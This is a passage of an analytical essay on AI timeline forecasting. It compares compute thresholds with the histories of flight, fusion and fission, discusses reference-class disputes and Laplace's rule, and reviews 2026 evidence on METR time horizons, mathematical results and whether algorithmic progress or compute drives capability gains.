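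Narayanan himself agrees that, by one definition, AGI has arrived. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, because the remaining barriers are outside the laboratory. People who define AGI as a system that thinks like a person can look at the same models and conclude that it is far away. A forecast of AGI by 2028 could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on which definition the judge uses.

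Unlike fusion's definitions, AI's can become either looser or stricter. Companies have reasons to loosen them, while sceptics often decide, once a machine passes a test, that the test did not require intelligence. Sceptics have been able to do this because AI has passed several milestones earlier than forecast. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer might need ten years to beat a top professional without a head start. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Todd's comparison of recent forecasts found that experts and superforecasters also tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress.

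But the early milestones are mostly tests, and predictions about whole jobs have been less accurate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would replace nearly all radiologists within about five years. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown, even though they have adopted AI eagerly. For decades, fusion likewise improved its plasma performance on schedule while the expected date of a power plant slipped.

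Someone who expects AI to follow fusion can therefore accept every early test result. The AI Futures Project's coding milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI, is a harder challenge to that view. The milestone describes a choice a business would make with its own money, so its definition is harder to weaken than that of "AGI" or "self-improvement".

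## Which features separate flight from fusion, and how much a few precedents prove

Optimists about AI cite the aeroplane and sceptics cite the fusion reactor. Choosing between them requires some idea of why one capability arrived soon after its resource passed a level and the other did not. The two histories suggest six features that might explain it:

- More of the resource makes the other problems easier.
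- The requirements are few, and people know what they are.
- The same rules hold as machines get bigger or more powerful.
- Trials are cheap and quick.
- A partly successful machine is already useful.
- The number that forecasters track is close to the capability itself.

The table scores flight and the two main kinds of fusion.

| Feature | Flight | Tokamaks | Laser fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the resource helps | Partly: power makes up for poor wings but not for poor balance | Partly: a stronger field raises gain but concentrates the exhaust | Partly: extra energy allows a sturdier capsule |
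| Few, known requirements | Yes: wings, power and control | No: a plant also needs tritium, durable walls and more | No: a plant also needs many shots a second |
| Same rules at larger scale | Mostly | No: confinement worsened with heating | No: capsule material mixed into the fuel |
| Cheap, quick trials | Yes: gliders | No: a new machine can take a decade | No: 20 to 30 ignition attempts a year |
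| Partial success useful | Partly: gliders taught control | Little: there is no electricity to sell | Yes, for weapons research |
| Tracked number close to the capability | No | Close to gain, far from a power station | Close to ignition, far from a power station |

Flight compares better than both kinds of fusion on scale, on how well its requirements were known, and on having cheaper trials. The other features don't separate flight from fusion. Flight even scores worst on how well the tracked number measured progress, because an engine's power-to-weight ratio doesn't measure balance. Maxim and Langley both failed with more powerful engines than the Wrights had.

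Several of these scores are open to dispute. For example, whether more of the resource helps a tokamak depends on which resource is meant. Heating power cancels out of the triple product, so someone who picks it would score the tokamak "no", while someone who picks magnetic field could reasonably argue for "yes".

The score for known requirements depends on the goal. A scientific gain of 1 takes only the conditions that Lawson worked out in 1955. Tokamaks score badly in the table because they are scored as power stations, while aeroplanes are scored on a 59-second flight. A fairer test for aeroplanes would be a profitable airline. Aviation historians usually credit the Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, as the first airliner that could profit from passengers alone. By that test, flight took another 33 years and needed reliable engines and radio navigation, which nobody had in 1903.

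"Mostly" is also too strong a word for how well flight scaled up. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a frame, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of its struts only fourfold, so each strut carries twice the stress. Langley enlarged a model that had flown well, and the full-sized frame was too weak.

### A chain reaction and a space thruster

Nuclear fission has one of the clearest thresholds in engineering. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous one. Every chain of fissions dies out if *k* is below 1, and the reaction grows by itself if *k* is above 1.

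In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked graphite blocks and uranium in layers, and they could measure how close they were to the threshold. While *k* is below 1, a single stray neutron leads on average to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons. That is 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The team counted neutrons as the pile grew and calculated that 57 layers would be enough. On December 2 they withdrew the last control rod and the reaction sustained itself, with *k* at about 1.0006. Its power doubled about every two minutes until Fermi stopped it at half a watt.

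Fermi's pile sustained a chain reaction as soon as it passed the critical size. His group had already tested about thirty smaller piles, and the number they tracked, the neutron multiplication factor *k*, described the chain reaction they wanted to achieve.

Yet even fission had a surprise at larger scale. In September 1944 the first big reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, started up and then died down within about a day. The reaction was producing xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and low-power piles had made too little of it to matter. As a precaution, DuPont's engineers had left room for a third more fuel than the physicists' design required, and filling that space overcame the xenon. Generating electricity for a power grid also took longer than achieving a chain reaction. The first reactor to do so, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, began supplying a grid in 1954.

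Electric rocket propulsion was once as much of a joke as fusion. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls people saying it was 30 years away and always would be. An electric thruster expels charged gas much faster than a chemical rocket expels its exhaust, so a spacecraft needs far less propellant. Turchi noted that hundreds of spacecraft were using electric propulsion, and SpaceX's Starlink network alone now has thousands of satellites with electric thrusters.

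Turchi credits frequent trials with short waits between them, and worries that useful fusion experiments are too big and expensive for that. He works at Compact Fusion Systems, so his diagnosis favours his employer's approach, but he has a good case. In one common type of thruster, electrons leak across the magnetic field faster than simple theory predicts. Engineers still can't fully calculate the leak, but they built, tested and adjusted the thrusters until they worked. Tokamak physicists faced a similar problem with machines that took years to build.

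| Feature | Fission chain reaction | Electric propulsion |
|---|---|---|
| More of the resource helps | Yes: extra fuel overcame the xenon | Yes: more electric power gives more thrust |
| Few, known requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Same rules at larger scale | Mostly | Partly |
| Cheap, quick trials | Yes | Yes |
| Partial success useful | Only as a measurement | Yes: a weak thruster can hold a satellite in position |
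| Tracked number close to the capability | Yes | Nobody set a level to track |

Electric propulsion is a weak precedent for threshold forecasts, because the forecasters were decades early and the joke didn't include a specific threshold. If it still counts as a success, known requirements and cheap trials each match the outcome in all five cases.

### Explanations chosen after the outcome

That match could easily be due to chance. Suppose a coin toss decided every "yes" and "no" in the table. Any one feature would match the outcomes of flight, tokamaks and laser fusion one time in eight, so a list of six features would contain at least one perfect match 55 percent of the time. With five cases instead of three, the chance drops to 17 percent, but it rises to 47 percent if someone considers twenty features and keeps the best. People rarely write down the features they discard. Whoever fills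 in the table also knows which machines worked, which could bias their answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has pressed this objection for two decades, often against the economist Robin Hanson. They disagree about the "outside view", which means ignoring a project's details and asking how similar projects turned out. It works well for routine tasks. *Inside/Outside View* describes students who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Hanson concludes that technology forecasters should also look for a class of similar cases.

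Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that outside forecasting works only where somebody can look up what happened the last dozen times people tried much the same thing. He said that no such record exists for AI, and that people who look for analogies have usually already decided on the answer. Hanson had suggested collecting past predictions of events that seemed unlike anything before, checking how many came true and how long they took, and running a regression on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had chosen even this class with a result in mind, and asked why he shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead.

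He thinks a careful list of criteria would not help, because it adds "independent opportunities for motivated cognition on each list item". The six features above are such a list. He later called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". A commenter in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* also complains that people search selectively for a class that supports their view.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses the argument against forecasts based on the brain. Yudkowsky imagines a debate with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second, his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator reached about 36 trillion, but human-level AI did not follow.

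Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given amount of knowledge requires. Only the first of these is easy to graph. The supply of computing power is rising, and the requirement falls as knowledge accumulates, so at some point the supply will meet the requirement. Nobody can say when, because the falling requirement can't be plotted.

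He tests the method by applying it to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that the forecast from computation sounds better only because people know less about how they use computation. He also predicts that somebody in 2040 will look back and find a trend that AI had followed all along, although nobody can identify that trend beforehand.

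Events since 2021 have supported Yudkowsky only in part. Ajeya Cotra's brain-based report gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky expected it sooner, and thought that if it took decades it would come by a method nobody could yet describe. The shorter timeline looks right, but no new paradigm has appeared. Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress, the input she had researched least, as Astral Codex Ten points out. She relied mostly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed a slower rate. Yudkowsky was therefore right that knowledge was the hardest input to forecast, but researchers have since measured it, which he had doubted anyone could do sensibly.

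### What AI's own forecasts can teach

AI's past forecasts may seem a more natural comparison than aeroplanes or reactors. In a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that people often exaggerate the early hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 percent expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

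Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts. Most came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Contractors assembled the collection for an institute co-founded by Yudkowsky, who belonged to the futurist circle. The contractors may simply have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern.

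Muehlhauser's research partly answers the complaint about hindsight, because it shows that some people named the missing requirements in advance. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that computers were bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He thought such tasks might need a new type of machine that spread each function over many components. Four years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of the day, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who had spent more than 40 hours studying the field in the 1960s would have agreed more with Shannon than with the optimists, though he says he can't be sure.

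In a 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, power and balance, and said that only balance remained to be solved. The same year, he told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years. He was right about the missing requirement, but the brothers flew in 1903, 48 years earlier than he had predicted.

### How much a handful of cases is worth

Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a count of past cases into a probability for the next one. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability of another success is

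(s + 1) / (n + 2)

as if the record had begun with one extra success and one extra failure. In the table, a success means that the capability arrived soon after its resource passed the level. The last column uses the same method but starts from odds of one in ten instead of one in two, which changes the formula to (s + 1) / (n + 10).

| Precedents counted | Successes | Laplace's rule | Starting from one in ten |
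|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 10% |
| Flight | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | 18% |
| Flight and fusion | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 17% |
| Flight, fusion and fission | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | 23% |
| The same, with electric propulsion as a success | 3 of 4 | 2/3 | 29% |
| The same, with electric propulsion as a failure | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 21% |

The arithmetic supports Kokotajlo's view that flight is weak evidence. The starting odds matter more than any precedent in the table. The fractions are also very uncertain. With flight, fusion and fission counted, Laplace's method gives an average success rate of 3/5, but there is a 90 percent chance that the underlying rate is between 25 and 90 percent.

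The answer also depends on which cases are included. Counting tokamaks and laser fusion as separate failures lowers 3/5 to 1/2. Then counting the National Ignition Facility as a success, on the grounds that a slightly better shot achieved ignition, raises it to 2/3. People who argue about such lists have proposed space colonies and molecular nanotechnology as further failures, which would lower the original 3/5 to 3/7. Others have proposed mass production, electrification and artificial fertiliser as successes, which would raise it to 3/4. Few of these cases involved a forecast tied to a measurable level, but someone determined to include them could find such a forecast.

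Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AI. He counted each year since 1956, when the field began, as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20 percent chance over the 16 years to 2036. He rejected this result because the rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year, so in 1956 it would have given a 97 percent chance of human-level AI by 1986.

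Davidson's estimate for 2036 fell to 4 percent when he set the first year's chance at 1 in 300 instead, and rose to 15 percent when he counted increases in compute, rather than years, as trials. His overall figure was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and he wrote that choosing the comparison classes took highly subjective judgement. He deliberately left out how well AI systems perform, imagining a forecaster isolated since 1956 who heard each year only about researchers, compute and whether anyone had succeeded. The estimate is therefore a starting point, and developments in AI since 2021 give a great deal of evidence for revising it.

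Applied to years, the rule also reproduces the joke about fusion. After *n* years of failure, the chance of failing for another *m* years is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). That equals one half when *m* is n + 1, so the wait for even odds of success is always about as long as the time already spent. Turchi remembers promises that followed this pattern. After 10 years of research the reactor was supposed to be 10 years away, after 20 years it was 20, and after 30 it was 30. The forecasters had plans and budgets to work from, but they did no better than someone who knew only how long people had been trying.

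Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does especially badly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. A few precedents are a very short record. In Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests looking at several classes of similar cases and thinking harder if they disagree. Flight and fusion disagree, so on his advice a forecaster has to examine AI itself.

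### Heninger's comparison of the industries

Heninger, who worked in fusion before turning to AI policy, compared the two industries in 2025 and listed six similarities. Both are emerging technologies that could greatly affect the world economy, and both feel futuristic. About ten companies and governments dominate each field. Building something impressive in either cost about a billion dollars, and the leading companies were about the same size after he adjusted for age.

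None of these similarities bears on whether passing a threshold brings a capability, because Heninger was asking why AI companies race each other while most fusion companies cooperate. He thinks the incentives are similar, so the difference must come from culture. Fusion's habit of cooperation goes back at least to 1969, when Soviet physicists invited British colleagues to Moscow to measure the temperature in their T-3 tokamak for themselves. The similarity in spending no longer holds, since AI companies now spend far more than fusion companies.

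A commenter replied that fusion had not yet had its "GPT-3 moment". OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 led many companies to believe their goals were within reach, and they then stopped cooperating. Heninger predicted that success would not change fusion this way. He expects Commonwealth Fusion Systems to still be supplying its magnet tape, or planning to supply it, to at least three other start-ups after SPARC passes a gain of 5.

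Other readers thought the technologies differ. One argued that fusion would replace existing power plants, while AI could change almost every kind of work and reward whoever develops it first. Heninger answered that cheap energy did transform nearly everything in the Industrial Revolution, and that nobody knows whether AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. Another reader pointed out that each fusion plant takes decades to design, license and build, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy. If that holds for AI, the gap between a first working system and widespread use could be much shorter than fusion's.

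The commenter who raised GPT-3 also noted that AI systems can help build their successors. Electricity from a fusion plant would be no more useful for designing the next plant than electricity from coal. Aeroplanes, chain reactions and thrusters did not help design their successors either, so none of the five precedents shows how quickly a technology improves when it can help design the next version.

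## Can more compute make up for a missing ingredient?

People who expect AI to follow flight and those who expect it to follow fusion disagree most about substitution, which means using more of one resource to make up for a missing or poor ingredient. A strong engine could make up for bad wings, but extra heating could not make up for a tokamak's leaky plasma, because the plasma leaked more as the heating increased. If compute works like the engine, whatever today's AI lacks will matter less as training runs grow, but if it works like the heating, AI has a hidden requirement, and growth in compute can't be used to predict when somebody will meet it.

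### Fusion as an objection

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that size and training time are the key variables for AI. The commenter thought this claim was weaker than the claim that fusion depends on temperature and pressure and that controlling the plasma is a detail.

Kokotajlo conceded that control might belong on AI's list too. He believed that fusion researchers had matched the sun's temperature and pressure for some time, so they must have lacked control. That was roughly true of laser-driven capsules, for an instant, but a tokamak's plasma is hotter than the centre of the sun and has a pressure of only a few atmospheres. He guessed that a hotter, denser plasma is no easier to control. He argued that more compute does make AI easier, because researchers can use it to search for better designs, and because a bigger network trained for longer can compensate for faults such as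 slow learning from data. He thought this made AI more like flight than like fusion, though he did not regard the argument as conclusive.

The reader then defended fusion, arguing that the sun produces very little power for its size, so reactors always had to do more than match it. The sun's core releases less than 300 watts per cubic metre, while SPARC's designers aim for about 7 million. The reader also pointed to hydrogen bombs, where enough temperature and pressure make control unnecessary, and expected instabilities and neutron damage to look like secondary problems in the long run. Kokotajlo, who knew less about fusion, accepted the argument and stopped treating fusion as a counterexample.

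He conceded too easily, because a bomb releases fusion energy by brute force, but a power plant has to release it without destroying the building around it. The National Ignition Facility's jump in yield during 2021 came from better targets, while its laser energy hardly changed.

The reader's other example was stronger. Suppose engineers wanted to build self-copying robots the size of cells, and had a machine that could put every atom in a cubic millimetre exactly where they chose. They would still not know where to put the atoms, though the machine would help them test ideas.

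### Enabling research or replacing insight

The reader used this example to distinguish two ways a resource can help, which Kokotajlo's essay had blurred. It can enable research by letting people build designs, test them and learn which problems to solve, or it can replace insight by making worse designs good enough. An engine does both. It gets an inventor into the air to find out what goes wrong, and a more powerful one will also lift a worse design.

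A resource threshold is useful to a forecaster only if the resource can replace insight. In that case, even a mediocre design works past some level, so the date when the resource reaches that level is informative. A resource that only enables research speeds up a search of unknown length. The National Ignition Facility's laser mostly enabled research, since its users needed 13 more years to find a target that worked.

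Kokotajlo did not see why this should matter for AI, since either way compute helps people find what is missing. AI systems run on computers, and researchers can test many of the abilities they care about without building a robot, so more compute lets them try more designs. At the extreme, they could simulate the whole history of evolution. Cotra's 2020 report estimated that this would take about 10⁴¹ operations, 17 orders of magnitude more than the largest training runs of the time.

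The reader answered that search uses up the compute that made large models attractive. Suppose a company has 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a brain performs while growing up. If it spreads them over a billion candidate designs, each gets 10¹⁵, about one second of a brain's activity. If it instead gives each candidate the full 10²⁴, searching only a thousand designs takes 10²⁷. That search succeeds only if one of the thousand is nearly right, in which case scale or earlier research has already supplied most of the ingredients.

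Kokotajlo and the reader ended up closer than they had started. Kokotajlo agreed that a successful search through a thousand designs would imply that little was missing, and the reader also expected transformative AI fairly soon, because the remaining challenges did not look very big. They still disagreed about how good anybody's ideas were, and neither had a way to measure that in 2021.

### Passing the human-lifetime level

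Events since then offer a partial test. Cotra estimated the human-lifetime anchor by multiplying the brain's computing speed by the time a person takes to grow up. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that speed at around 10¹⁵ operations per second, with anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Multiplying by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, gives 10²⁴ operations, with a range from 10²² to 10²⁶.

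| Brain's speed (operations per second) | Lifetime total | When training runs passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low) | 10²² | By 2017, with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero |
| 10¹⁵ (central) | 10²⁴ | About 2022, with Google's PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ (high) | 10²⁶ | About 2025, with xAI's Grok 3, by outside estimates |

Cotra gave the anchor only about 5 percent of the weight in her forecast. Shorty, the optimist in Kokotajlo's essay, takes it much more seriously and expects human-level AI "or at least AI with strategically relevant skills, like politics and science" within a few years of the crossing.

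On the central estimate, the weaker version has done well. ChatGPT appeared seven months after PaLM. Four years after PaLM, AI models were solving open problems in mathematics and writing most of the code at leading AI companies. These are strategically relevant skills in science, though nobody has shown that AI has such skills in politics. The stronger version, an AI that can do everything people can, has not come true.

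The range makes the forecast hard to score. On the low estimate, AI passed the level nine years ago, which is longer than the few years the forecast allowed. On the high estimate, it passed less than two years ago, so those few years are not yet up. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that training runs were already "pretty much" at the milestone. He also allowed for up to three further orders of magnitude, since Shorty had said only that success would come shortly after the crossing. That would raise the level to 10²⁷, which few if any training runs have reached. The forecast has therefore not been proved wrong, but partly because it was imprecise.

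### How far time horizons have grown

The best-known measure of what followed comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agents' working time, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

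In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

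The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, including the attempts that failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between individuals could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be 12 hours or 62. That would move a forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. A bias that grew with task length would be more serious, because it could distort the trend itself. This could happen if METR's strongest testers tended to work on the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

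A 27-hour horizon is only partial evidence of general ability, because METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, so a 27-hour task is one that a capable new hire could do in 27 hours. Someone who knows the project might finish it much sooner. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

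METR's results for a GPT-5 agent bear on Narayanan's distinction between agents that always fail on the same tasks and agents that may fail on any task. The agent had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does report improvement on work that is hard to score, so the gap may not be permanent. But these tasks matter to the argument, because choosing what to measure is a large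 part of AI research.

### What the mathematics shows

The mathematics results of 2026 are the strongest evidence that AI can find ideas. A month before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project.

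This is hard to describe as retrieval or imitation, because the proofs did not exist before. Either the people who argued in 2021 that neural networks lacked an ingredient needed for original mathematics were wrong, or researchers found that ingredient within five years, and both outcomes fit the history of flight.

The results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it received. That is a very good result in mathematics, because a failed attempt uses only compute and a checker can reject it. People also chose the problems. The evidence therefore supports substituting compute for a missing ingredient where answers are easy to check, but it doesn't show whether this works where checking is the hard part.

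### How much was compute, and how much was method

The companies' own figures suggest that larger training runs did not cause most of the rise in time horizons, so the rise alone does not show that compute has been replacing insight.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵. If those estimates are right, these much more capable Claude models took less than five times as much compute to train as GPT-4.

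An Anthropic founder clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, as reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov cautions that "most" models could leave out the largest and strongest ones, so the company's best model may still have needed more than 10²⁶.

OpenAI's data support the same conclusion for 2023 to 2025. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this loss for 13 of the company's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must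 have come from what it did after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length before answering.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, which Epoch AI measured in September. The reinforcement learning behind the gap also used compute, but more pretraining would not obviously have closed it, and someone had to work out the new kind of training first.

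This episode is AI's closest parallel to the Wright brothers' work on control. Long reasoning was a missing ingredient that pretraining had not supplied, and researchers found a way to train it about two years after runs passed the central human-lifetime level. Compute made the discovery possible but did not remove the need for it. Pretraining has been improving again since early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and find that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February than it did between 2022 and then. The measure has weaknesses, since OpenAI tested on a small set drawn from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Either a bigger run or a better method can also lower the loss, so the acceleration alone does not show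 which was responsible.

### Is AI now finding the missing methods?

If AI can supply some of the insight that researchers need, then compute can replace some insight indirectly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Cotra, who now works at METR, expects much faster AI progress than she did in her 2020 report. The subtitle of her 2026 piece, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

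Much of this depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have proposed two interpretations.

One concerns the supply of compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

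software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If progress doubles while research compute stays the same, labour, including AI labour, must have grown 3.5-fold. Progress would also double if labour and compute both doubled, and compute would then account for 45 percent of the gain. The second case is plausible because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has good reason to buy more chips to test them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. In this account chips are an enabler in the reader's sense, and an AI with many ideas still has to wait for them.

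The other interpretation is that Anthropic adopted an old method late. In November the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in an ongoing thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance were driving a general acceleration, the frontier should have sped up twice. Instead each company sped up once, which looks like the same training method arriving at different times. The data are sparse, and both explanations could be partly true. The difference matters for a forecast because a company can switch to a given method only once, while help from AI could keep growing.

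### Thresholds that drift

Better methods also change what a given amount of compute can do. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a task that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. The table compares this rate with the threefold rate from the reassessment of Cotra's report and a rumoured tenfold rate.

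| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Tenfold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

Lawson's conditions for fusion do not drift in this way, because they come from the physics of the fuel. A capsule or tokamak that falls short this year will fall short by the same amount next year unless somebody improves it. Flight is closer to AI, since better wings and propellers reduced the power an aeroplane needed.

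A training run at the human-lifetime level would therefore achieve more now than in 2022. At the threefold and sixfold rates, a run as large as PaLM's would today achieve what would have taken 80 to 1,300 times as much compute in 2022. If human-level AI arrives in 2028 from a run of 10²⁶ operations, Shorty could claim that the level was nearly right, and Longs could reply that six years of new ideas had made it so close. Cotra avoided part of this problem by estimating how much compute would be enough with 2020 methods, then adjusting for progress each year, though at too slow a rate.

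Regulators face the same drift. Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for deciding which models a law should cover, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of improvement.

Pachocki suggested that companies base shared limits on pretraining loss instead. That would solve part of the problem, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss just as a bigger run does. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, an objection Kaplan also makes, so GPT-4o and o3 would have landed on the same side of any such limit. Nor has anyone been able to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the OpenAI graph: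 "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

### Experiments that could settle it

The clearest test would be to train models with the same method at several sizes and compare them. AI companies routinely do this when they plan a large run, but they seldom publish the results. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that the comparison is difficult because some methods help only in large runs, so the effects of compute and method can't be cleanly separated.

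In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better methods. The table shows how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match each combination of methods and compute, as a multiple of the 2025 model's compute.

| | Size of the 2025 run | Size of the 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 methods | 1 | 3 |
| 2026 methods | 2.5 | 10 |

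Scaling up alone gives a factor of 3 and better methods alone give 2.5, which multiply to 7.5, but the actual gain is 10. The extra third comes from combining the two, so it can't be credited to either one alone. Companies probably calculate the gain from methods as 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, when the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

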